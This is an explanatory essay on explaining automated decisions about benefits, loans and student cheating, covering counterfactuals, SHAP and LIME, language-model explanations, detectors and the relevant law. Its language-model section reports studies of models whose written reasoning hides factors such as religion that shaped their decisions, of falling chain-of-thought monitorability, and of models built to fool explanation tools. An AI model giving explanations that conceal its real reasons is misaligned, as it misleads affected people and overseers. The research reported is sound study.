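Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts, a counterfactual about her debts might alert her to the mistake, but an equally true one about another input would not. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the figures it holds and ask whether they are right. Similarly, if the office showed Ms A the dates on file, she could point out that they were wrong without learning anything about the model.

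### Letting people ask their own questions

A decision-maker that chooses from many true counterfactuals has a motive to choose a harmless one. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this *explanation hacking*. To counter this, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. Ms A might first ask what would have happened if her forms had been on time, and learn that the model would not have flagged her. She might then ask about a different household type and find that the estimate stays at 0.30. That would rule out the suspicion that her household type affected the estimate, at least when nothing else is changed.

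Huang and Grote limit the number of questions mainly to protect privacy. With enough answers, somebody could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People could also use the answers to manipulate their inputs, and those who are already well off would find this easiest. But with a limited number of questions, people might miss mistakes that further questions would have revealed.

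Many people would also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't think of any relevant change in her life until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest help from case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes, but admit that this would be expensive. Even with this help, Ms A could not ask about her stay in hospital, because the model has no input for it.

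Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, mainly to find out whether a mistake in their data affected the decision. This may be the best use of a counterfactual. Once Ms A has proof that her forms arrived on time, rerunning the model with the correct dates would show whether the mistake caused the flag. If it did, that can be a ground for reversing the decision.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

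People might also hope to catch a model's mistakes by noticing that an explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German credit records. Their model rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. The difference is tiny and in the wrong direction, because a larger loan should be harder to get. LIME's positive weight for loan size also suggested that asking for more helped the applicant.

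The model in this example, a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit, performed poorly. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, whereas accepting everyone would have been correct in about 70%. If a lender used it anyway, would the odd explanation prove that the rejection was a mistake?

Freiesleben and colleagues prove three theorems about such clashes. In each, they assume the person's intuition is correct and ask what follows about cases within a small distance *ε* of hers. As before, *d(x)* is the decision someone's features warrant, and *d̂(x)* is the decision the model produces. The true and estimated probabilities are *p(x)* and *p̂(x)*.

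Theorem 1 concerns the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If a person and her counterfactual are less than *ε* apart and warrant the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, because it gives them different decisions. Its decision *d̂(x)* therefore differs from the warranted decision *d(x)* in at least one case near hers, but the error may be about the counterfactual rather than about her.

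The following counterexample shows how. Imagine a lender that measures each applicant's finances on a scale from 0 to 1. The true probability that an applicant will repay happens to equal her position on the scale, so *p(x)* = *x*, and the lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong:

*p̂(x)* = 2*x* if *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise

As a result, the model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender rejects her. She learns that at 0.26 her estimate would have been 0.52 and she would have got the loan. If "near" means within 0.1, the two cases are near each other. She objects that such similar people should get the same decision, and she is right. However, the true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the lender should reject both, and its mistake is approving applicants at 0.26.

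Theorem 2 applies when more of an input should never make the result worse, as with income in a loan decision, so the true probability *p(x)* never falls as the input rises. Suppose LIME gives that input a negative weight *w*, and varies the inputs independently of one another in its invented cases. If the average squared error between LIME's formula and the model is smaller than the variance of *w* times the input across those cases, then *p̂(x)* differs from *p(x)* somewhere nearby. This is because a curve that never falls gets closest to a falling line by staying flat, and its average squared error then equals that variance. A model that follows the falling line more closely can't match the true probabilities everywhere.

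This conclusion is weaker than that of Theorem 1, because a wrong probability need not lead to a wrong decision. In the same example, an applicant at 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80. LIME would correctly show that the estimates around her fall as people's finances improve. That pattern is absurd, but the lender is still right to approve her and everybody within 0.1 of her.

Theorem 3 concerns intuitions that certain facts are sufficient for a decision, such as that anyone with enough savings should get a loan. Suppose an anchor points to the opposite decision with precision 1 − *δ*. If more than a share *δ* of the nearby cases meet both the anchor's conditions and those in the intuition, the model is wrong about at least one nearby case, because it departs from the anchor's decision too rarely to get all the shared cases right.

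The theorem's wording obscures an important exception. If having enough savings really is sufficient for approval, and the applicant has enough, then rejecting her was wrong. But she can show this from her savings and the rejection letter, without an anchor. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the applicant does not meet the rule's conditions, and the error concerns a neighbour who does.

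Most models make mistakes somewhere near most people, so a nearby mistake is weak evidence against a particular decision. The intuition may also be wrong. A lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes come with irregular work. The theorems show that a clash with intuition is not enough to overturn a decision, but it may be enough to justify a review, which is the lower standard Huang and Grote set for contestation. Someone who was refused a loan but would have got a slightly larger one has good reason to ask for a review.

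### Disagreement and innocent-looking explanations

Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to their credit model. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' lists of the ten most important, but only one appeared in both top threes. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The two rankings of the eight shared inputs had a correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean identical order), which could easily be due to chance with so few inputs.

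They also looked at whether each input raised or lowered the estimated risk. Income pushed the estimate in one direction in 53% of the cases they explained and in the other direction in the rest. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because the same income can be plenty for a small loan and too little for a large one. But a general statement such as "income lowers risk" would be wrong for about half of those applicants.

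Different models can also rank the same inputs differently. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on credit-card records from Taiwan. The inputs with the most and the least predictive power tended to keep their places in the SHAP rankings, while others moved a great deal. So the first reason on an applicant's list may be fairly stable, but the third or fourth may depend on which model the lender built.

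These disagreements let an organisation choose the explanation that looks best without saying anything false. Lateness sounds like a fairer reason than moving house, so Ms A's office could compare her with people just under the threshold, which ranks late forms first. It could tell her about the counterfactual for late forms and leave out the one for moving. A lender could build a sensitive input into a composite such as the loan grade, and the attributions would then barely show that input.

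A dishonest developer could go further by exploiting how LIME and SHAP work. Both run the model on invented cases, some of which don't resemble any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a model that detects the invented cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. The explanation would then accurately describe the model's behavior only on the invented cases, and Ms A couldn't tell this from the explanation she receives.

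### Reasons written by language models

Few people can make much sense of a list of attributions, so some developers give the list to a language model and ask it to explain the list in a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng tested this with phi-2, a small language model. They told it which inputs had mattered most and in which direction, and asked it to describe them in plain words. One applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default, mainly because of the size of the loan.

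The language model's paragraph didn't mention the size of the loan. It gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the risk, although according to the attributions all three had lowered the estimate. The paragraph was fluent, and a quick reading would have missed the errors. This is one case with a small model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and much stronger models are now available. But Pratama and Tseng's remedy is easy to apply with any model. Software can check that each input in the paragraph was on the list, that its direction is right and that the paragraph includes the most important one. If any check fails, the lender can send a standard text instead.

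A language model can also make the decision itself and write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what drove the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect, compared the decisions, and checked whether the models' reasoning cited that difference.

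Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the debt-to-income ratio, but its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A single pair could differ by chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion.

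Every model in the study had at least one such hidden influence. Most effects were between two and six percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The researchers discarded 42% of the factors they considered, to limit unintended changes, but the edits may still sometimes have changed more than they intended. Each application contained a respectable reason for either decision, so nobody could have found the influence of religion by reading one explanation carefully.

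Other researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one such test, in which three reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But that test used only one kind of hint, and a study without planted hints found that models' reasoning is frequently unfaithful there too. Faithfulness also depends on the task, so a good result on exam questions may not hold for benefit claims.

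There is also evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, mostly about people described in tables of data, such as whether an employee would soon leave. Five other models then predicted each judge's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. If *a*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is:

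(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, would remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error and score about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information specific to its behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. The explanations would be useful, though imperfect, to a developer studying thousands of decisions, but an official writing to one claimant can't tell whether the explanation she has is one of the misleading ones.

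Language models have been less reliable when asked what would have changed their decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict people's incomes from their age and education, then asked each model to change those details to reverse its prediction. The changes worked 97% of the time on average, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%. A lender that relied on such advice might tell applicants to do far more than they needed to, or too little to change the decision.

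Changing the input and running the model again is a better way to test a stated reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Google's Gemma model made a mistake about a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, and when they replaced them with "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped another model predict what such changes would do. An office that wants to know whether religion affected a decision should therefore run the application many times with and without the applicant's religion, rather than rely on the model's own account.

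Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer models are not necessarily easier to check. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its written reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing. They recommend that developers publish five such measures, including faithfulness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published some but not all of the five.

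A language model's stated reason can still be worth following up. If the model writes that Ms A has undeclared wages, the caseworker can look for the wage record and the claim form. If the caseworker bases her decision on those documents, it doesn't matter whether the model described its own reasoning faithfully. But if the office lets the model decide and copies its paragraph into the letter, that paragraph may not contain the reason for the decision.

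## What does an explanation that names observed behaviour contain?

The caseworker found two conflicting documents in Ms A's file. An employer had reported paying Ms A £640 in wages for March, but on 2 April Ms A had declared no earnings for that month. Ms A can check both, because she has a copy of her declaration and knows whether she worked for that employer.

### Behaviour and the things people mistake for it

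*Observed behaviour* is a dated act or event, recorded by a named source, that someone can check without the model. An official could write any of these five statements about Ms A, but only the first describes observed behaviour.

| Statement about Ms A | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| On 2 April she declared no earnings for March | Observed behaviour |
| She is careless with paperwork | Inferred trait |
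| She lives in a shared house | Group membership |
| The office overpaid her housemate last year | Association with someone else |
| The file contains no reply to the office's letter of 9 March | Gap in the data |

Carelessness is a conclusion drawn from particular incidents, so the office should name them. Living in a shared house may help predict errors, but it isn't evidence of what Ms A wrote on her form. The overpayment to her housemate would matter only if she had some part in it, for example by signing his claim.

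The missing reply is the easiest to misread, because an official may take it to mean that Ms A ignored the letter. The office has observed only that its file contains no reply. She may never have received the letter, or the office may have misfiled her answer, as the Dutch tax authority did with some parents' papers.

Some observations are accurate but irrelevant. Ms A's two changes of address are dated and on file, but moving house doesn't make a claim wrong. Other observations prove less than they seem to. The stamp on a late form records when the office handled it, not when she posted it.

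This definition leaves out some of the best predictors, such as age. Young adults reoffend more often than older people, so a parole board that ignored age would make worse forecasts. Age can also justify decisions that accuse nobody, such as a hospital's choice to invite everyone over 50 for a scan. But Ms A's age could never show that she left wages off a form. A parole board can't observe a crime that hasn't happened, so it can reasonably give age some weight if it admits doing so. It should also name things the prisoner has done, such as a fight last June, because he can explain or dispute those, while he can do nothing about his age at first arrest.

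### The parts of an explanation

An adequate explanation of a decision to correct Ms A's payment would have seven parts:

1. **What someone observed, when, and who recorded it.** Here, these are the employer's report of 31 March and Ms A's form of 2 April.
2. **Why it bears on the outcome.** Earnings reduce this benefit, so missing wages mean an overpayment. Ms A could dispute this even if the wages are hers, for instance if the rules ignored the first £700 a month.
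3. **What the model contributed.** It selected her claim for a check.
4. **How sure the decision-maker is.** The confidence statement that came with the flag was about flagged claims in general. The caseworker now has to judge how likely it is that the wage record is really Ms A's.
5. **What the decision-maker doesn't know.** The two documents don't show whether Ms A forgot the wages or hid them.
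6. **What would change the conclusion.** Proof that another person earned the wages would be enough.
7. **Who decided, and what that person read first.** Ms A needs someone who can answer her questions.

The office needed only the flag and the confidence statement to open the file. An accusation of fraud would also need evidence that she left out the wages on purpose.

### Four explanations for Ms A

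Suppose the office has recalculated her payment for March. It could explain this in four ways. The first three are short:

- "Your claim scored 97, which is high risk."
- "The main factors in your score were your two changes of address and your late forms."
- "If all your forms had arrived on time, we would not have selected your claim."

The fourth has all seven parts:

> On 31 March 2026 Harlow Bakery reported paying you £640 in wages for that month. Your form of 2 April gives your March earnings as nil. Earnings reduce this benefit, so we have recalculated your March payment. We checked your claim because a computer model selected it on 6 May, using your changes of address, late forms and household type. About three in ten of the claims it selects turn out to be wrong. The model had no information about your wages, and we did not use its score to recalculate your payment. We matched the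 wages to you by insurance number and date of birth. Of the last 200 records we matched this way, 190 belonged to the right person. We do not know why the wages are missing from your form, and we are not accusing you of leaving them out on purpose. If the wages are not yours, or if you declared them elsewhere, please tell us and we will look at this again. R. Osei, a caseworker, made this decision on 14 May after reading your form and the employer's report.

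Suppose the wages belong to a namesake, and a clerk typed the wrong insurance number. Ms A would not learn from the first three explanations that the office had found any wages. She might spend weeks proving that she posted her forms on time. Even if she succeeded, the wage record would still be on her file and the office would have no reason to change its decision. After reading the fourth explanation, she could ask the bakery for a letter confirming that the wages were not hers.

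She is asking why the office recalculated her payment, but the list of factors and the counterfactual explain only why it opened her file. They may both be true, and they would help her if she wanted to complain about being selected.

The figure of 190 in 200 is also a group rate, but it helps the office decide how far to trust a report about this particular case, as a witness's record of getting colours right would. One match in twenty is wrong, so the office should, if it can, ask Ms A about the wages before it takes any money back.

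### Why the letter must not credit the model with the wage record

The statement "Our system found that you had undeclared wages" would be simpler but false. Earnings were not among the model's inputs, so Ms A's score would still be 97 if the bakery withdrew its report.

The false version would also make the model look better than it is. A supervisor who read a hundred such letters would conclude that the model detects undeclared wages, and might decide that caseworkers could stop looking for them. Without that check, the office would be acting on a score that is wrong for 70% of the people it flags. The false version would also hide the model's real inputs from Ms A, who may have good grounds to object to one of them, such as household type.

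The wages are reason enough for the recalculation, so the decision would be just as sound if the letter left out the model. But nobody outside the office could then find out how it chooses whom to check. American defence lawyers have made a similar complaint about *parallel construction*. In 2013 Reuters reported that a Drug Enforcement Administration unit passed on tips from intelligence intercepts and told agents to conceal them by rebuilding the case as if it had begun with something else, such as a traffic stop. Even if agents did find drugs in the car, the defendant could not challenge a tip he didn't know about.

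### Terry v. Ohio

Since 1968, American police have had to name the behaviour that led them to stop someone. In 1963, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop window, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped all three, patted them down and found guns on two of them. In *Terry v. Ohio*, Warren (1968) wrote for the Supreme Court that such a stop is lawful if the officer can point to "specific and articulable facts" and reasonable inferences from them, rather than just a hunch.

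The Court accepted that each act, such as walking past a shop window, might have been innocent by itself. McFadden's explanation worked because he could describe the whole pattern and say why it suggested a robbery. He also had to justify the stop by what he knew beforehand, so the guns he found could not count, just as a wage record found on Thursday can't justify Monday's decision about Ms A. The Court allowed only a brief stop and a search for weapons on this evidence, and an arrest would have required more.

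An explanation can appear to meet this requirement without meeting it. New York police officers justified many stops by ticking "furtive movements" on a printed list, and in 2013 a federal judge held that the city's use of these stops was unconstitutional. The phrase sounds like a description of behaviour, but a bystander could hardly tell whether it applied. Anyone else watching the street could have contradicted McFadden's account of the dozen walks if it had been false.

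Even a specific and true fact can be a pretext. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes drug officers in Washington stopped a driver who had turned without signalling, and saw bags of crack cocaine in the car. The defendants argued that the traffic offence was an excuse, and that police could use such offences to stop Black drivers. The Supreme Court held that a real offence justifies a stop under the Fourth Amendment whatever the officer's motive, and that complaints about discrimination must be brought under a different part of the Constitution.

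Behaviour can also be an unintended proxy for group membership. If post often goes astray in shared houses, a rule that flags late forms will mostly flag people who live in them. Missing wages are a better ground for a check because they affect what Ms A is entitled to, wherever she lives. But even an honest letter to one claimant cannot show that the office checks some groups more than others, so the office also has to publish figures on whom it checks.

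### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

A more recent rule of this kind, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the reason is that the law should judge people on what they have done and not on what a system predicts they will do. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Their examples of such traits and characteristics include nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

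The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity", as myctrl.tools' *Article 5.1(d)* reproduces the text. "Already" means the facts must come first. Police who have a witness and a stolen car may use AI to help them assess a suspect, but they would find it harder to claim the exemption if they began with a profile and then went looking for facts.

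Ms A's office begins with a profile, but the ban probably doesn't apply to it. The office uses its model to find wrong claims, including honest mistakes, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that administrative offences fall outside the ban. A separate ban on social scoring may matter more to benefit offices. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from data such as ethnic origin or skin colour.

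In one example, the guidelines also permit a system that picks out people in a crowd whose behaviour suggests they are about to commit a crime, provided that a person meaningfully assesses the result. This stretches the idea of an observed fact, because "suspicious behaviour", much like "furtive movements", is the system's own classification until somebody watches the footage and can describe what the person did.

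### Forecasts of violence and reports of suspicious payments

Many clinicians who assess the risk of violence use *structured professional judgement*, in which a published guide lists the factors to consider but the assessor draws the conclusion. The best-known guide, the HCR-20, lists ten factors about the person's history, five about their recent state and five about the circumstances they are likely to face. The assessor records the evidence for each factor, decides how relevant it is to the case, and describes whom the person might harm, in what situation, and what would make that less likely. She then rates the risk as low, moderate or high without adding up points.

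Some of the factors are traits or diagnoses, so the explanation is not purely about behaviour. Two assessors may also weigh the same incident differently, whereas a formula would treat it the same way each time. But a reader who disagrees with the rating can see which incidents it depends on. Research reviews have generally found that such judgements predict violence about as well as statistical tools do.

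American banks have to write similar accounts of past events. When their monitoring software raises an alert about unusual payments, an employee investigates, and the bank files a suspicious activity report if the suspicion remains. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, asks for a narrative of who did what, when, where and how, and why it is suspicious. An alert score would provide none of this information. In a useful narrative, the bank might write that a customer made eight cash deposits of $9,500 at four branches between 3 and 14 March. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so the pattern suggests the customer was trying to avoid a report.

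The bank may not tell the customer about the report, because he could move the money or destroy records. Benefit offices sometimes have the same worry about fraud suspects. This worry can justify delaying an explanation, or showing it only to a supervisor or judge at first, but it doesn't justify failing to write one. The office also has to give the person the explanation before it takes her money, so that she can respond to the evidence.

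Another common worry is that people will exploit what they learn, which is a real danger with indirect inputs. A claimant who knew that late forms raised her score could send them early and still leave out her wages. But if she learns that the office corrected her payment because wages were missing, the obvious way to avoid another correction is to declare them, which is what the office wants. The office can still keep some of its methods secret, such as which employers' records it compares and how often.

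### When a detector is the only witness

Cheating with AI is a harder case, because usually nobody saw the student do anything. The instructor has an essay and a percentage from a detector. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) lists some possible meanings of "98% AI-generated": the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look AI-written, a percentile, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability.

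Schnell also explains why no detector that sees only the finished text can be perfect. Imagine that every essay comes either from a human source, which produces text *x* with probability *P_H(x)*, or from an AI source, which produces it with probability *P_A(x)*. Both sources are equally common. The best possible detector chooses whichever source is more likely to have produced the text, and its average error is:

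*R* = ½ [1 − TV(*P_H*, *P_A*)]

TV, the *total variation*, measures how different the sources are. It is 0 if they produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. If it were 0.9, even the best possible algorithm would misjudge 5% of essays, because some texts could have come from either source. The sources may be easier to tell apart if the essay is longer or if there is evidence about how the student wrote it.

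Detectors can still be useful despite this limit. According to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, Turnitin found that its detector flagged 84.2% of AI-written documents and only 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, which the company assumed people had written. If 1,000 out of 10,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with those rates would flag 842 of them and 63 of the others, so 93% of its flags would be right. If only 100 were AI-written, it would flag 84 of them and 69 of the others, so only 55% would be right. Detectors have done much worse in other tests. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from a British think tank, cites an evaluation in which detectors averaged 39.5% accuracy on unmodified AI text.

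In one respect, a detector's flag is better evidence than Ms A's score, because AI-written text tends to cause a flag, and the student's essay would probably not have been flagged if she had written it herself. But a low average rate of false alarms can hide a very high rate for some writers. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. People had written all the essays, but the detectors flagged 61.3% of them on average. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

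The detectors were partly measuring how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Another team later built detectors specifically for essays from an American graduate admissions test, and found almost no errors and no bias against non-native speakers. So a detector can work well on the kind of writing its developers tested. But a student whose natural style is predictable may be flagged repeatedly, so a second flag adds little evidence to the first.

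### What universities and courts have decided

The University of Melbourne tells staff that a high score alone does not justify even an allegation. They must find other evidence, such as invented references, a marked difference from the student's earlier work, or unusual file data. An invented reference is the strongest of these because anyone can check whether the source exists. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court cited fabricated references when it upheld a student's dismissal.

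Even an invented reference in a thesis doesn't show how it got there. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes three rulings from the summer of 2026 by the Dutch Council of State, which held that a university must establish AI fraud beyond reasonable doubt. A Groningen student had submitted a thesis with false entries in its bibliography. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he provided an earlier version without the errors. The university also suspected three references in the main text, but the judge searched online and found a suitable source for each. The judge ruled that the student had been careless, which should lower his mark, but had not committed fraud.

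A Maastricht student blamed her errors on a poor internet connection and incomplete notes, and submitted the notes. The judge could not find the errors in the notes and concluded that fraud was the best explanation. This ruling is harder to defend, at least on the reported facts, because the best of several explanations can still leave reasonable doubt. But in both cases the student gave an account of specific events, and the judge checked it against documents.

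A university can also refuse to look at such documents. In one appeal, the University of Groningen argued that a student's intermediate work was irrelevant because it had marked only the final product. That is a fair point about the mark, but an accusation of fraud is about how the student produced the work, and drafts are some of the best evidence of that.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled a finding against an autistic first-year student whose essay had a Turnitin score of 100%. His parents had run it through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance of AI writing. The official who found him responsible ignored those results and then handled his appeal. The professor who had reported him later wrote that he had expected the university to reach its own decision, and encouraged the student to contest it. The judge found that the decision had no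 valid basis but did not rule on the detectors' accuracy. Both sides had relied on scores, none of which identified anything the student had done. A tutor had helped him with the essay and might have been able to describe how he wrote it.

The ombudsman for students in England and Wales (the OIA) asks universities for something close to the seven parts. Its *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and tells it to specify what in the work raised suspicion, share all the evidence, ask for notes and drafts, and give clear reasons. *AI and academic misconduct* describes a complaint by another autistic student, which the OIA upheld. A panel had compared the student's essay with earlier work without disclosing all of that work, and had not properly considered the student's planning notes. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

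### What drafts and version histories add

A version history can supply the missing observation. It might show that a student typed an essay over nine evenings, or that 1,200 words appeared at once at 11.40 on the night before the deadline. The second record is dated and specific, but it still needs explaining, because the student may have pasted the text from her own notes.

Developers are now building tools to collect this evidence. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) describes *Provena*, a tool that keeps the full edit history of students' work and marks where each section came from, so that an instructor can review the evidence instead of receiving a flag. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a writing platform they built that records typing, pasting and help from AI. They point out that a detector can't distinguish a student's own draft polished by AI, which a course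 may allow, from an AI draft polished by the student.

These records have weaknesses too. An AI agent can now operate a word processor and type an essay, so Zhu and colleagues added a second detector to estimate whether a person did the typing. This detector also produces a score, so the instructor again has to ask what the score is based on. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, keystroke rhythm could be used to distinguish composing from copying out AI text with high accuracy, but only for essays in English. Some writers who tried Humanly were also uneasy about such detailed recording.

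Students may feel forced to hand over much more than drafts. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had asked students for their internet search histories. Internal documents listed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and believes she missed out on a graduate job because of the delay. The university has since stopped asking for search histories and dropped its AI detector.

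Freiesleben and colleagues note that when people bring new evidence, they, rather than the decision-maker, have to explain why it should change the decision. That is reasonable when a student wants to use her drafts to clear herself, but unfair when a university treats missing drafts as a sign of guilt, because a missing draft is only a gap in the data. If a student wrote in a program that saves no history, the university can ask her to discuss the essay in person, so that it at least has answers that someone observed.

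## Which reasons does the law accept?

If Ms A had applied to an American bank for a loan, the bank could not have rejected her with a letter that gave only her score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination by lenders, gives rejected applicants a right to reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons it gives must include the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that she did not reach the qualifying score or to cite the lender's internal policies.

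### What American lenders have to name

Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that refuses someone because of a score must name factors the scoring system actually used, and it may not leave out a principal one. This applies even if the applicant would struggle to see how a factor relates to repaying a loan; the bureau's example is the age of her car. A lender also can't give an incomplete application as its reason if it had enough information to decide.

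However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's time at her address was too short. The stated reason must therefore be one the lender actually used, but it need not be a good one. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" can check whether the lender has the right car, but she can't tell whether it was too old or too new, or why its age should matter to a lender.

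The comments also cover the many lenders that combine a score with a human assessment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band that leads to a human assessment, and the lender then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Ms A's case is closest to the grey band, because her score sent her file to a caseworker but did not decide the outcome. A benefits office that followed the same rule would have to tell her about the wage record and the inputs behind the flag.

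### Two ways to choose the main reason

The comments describe two acceptable methods for choosing which factors to name. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

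Suppose a lender requires at least 200 points and an applicant scores 143. Her points come from her time at her current address, her credit references, the age of her credit history, the number of recent credit applications (inquiries), and her income.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 28 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
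| References | 20 | 45 | 25 | 52 | 32 |
| Credit age | 15 | 50 | 35 | 42 | 27 |
| Inquiries | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Income | 50 | 45 | −5 | 48 | −2 |
| **Total** | 143 | 210 | 67 | 216 | 73 |

The rejected applicant's main problem is a short credit history when she is compared with people who only just passed, and her references when she is compared with everyone who applied. A lender that gave only one reason could lawfully give either. If it gave two or more, it would list the same factors under both methods but in a different order, so the choice of method matters mainly to an applicant who assumes that the first reason is the most important.

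Ms A's attributions changed in the same way when we compared her claim with those just under the threshold instead of with a typical claim. The calculation is the same, because when a model adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average, which is the shortfall with its sign reversed.

If a model's inputs interact, there are no points to subtract, so the lender needs another method. The comments allow any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approved method. This standard is loose because the two approved methods can produce different leading reasons.

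In two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they could not pick the closest phrase from the bureau's sample form if it did not describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This made its view of complex models less clear, but lenders must still give specific reasons under the Act and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned the rules on discrimination, not the duty to give reasons.

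### When a score is already a decision

In the European Union, people's rights against automated decisions come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards, which for contracts and consent include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision.

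A company that only calculates scores can argue that this rule doesn't cover it, because somebody else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much each had counted. It said that these were trade secrets and that its clients made the actual decisions.

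The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not give her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

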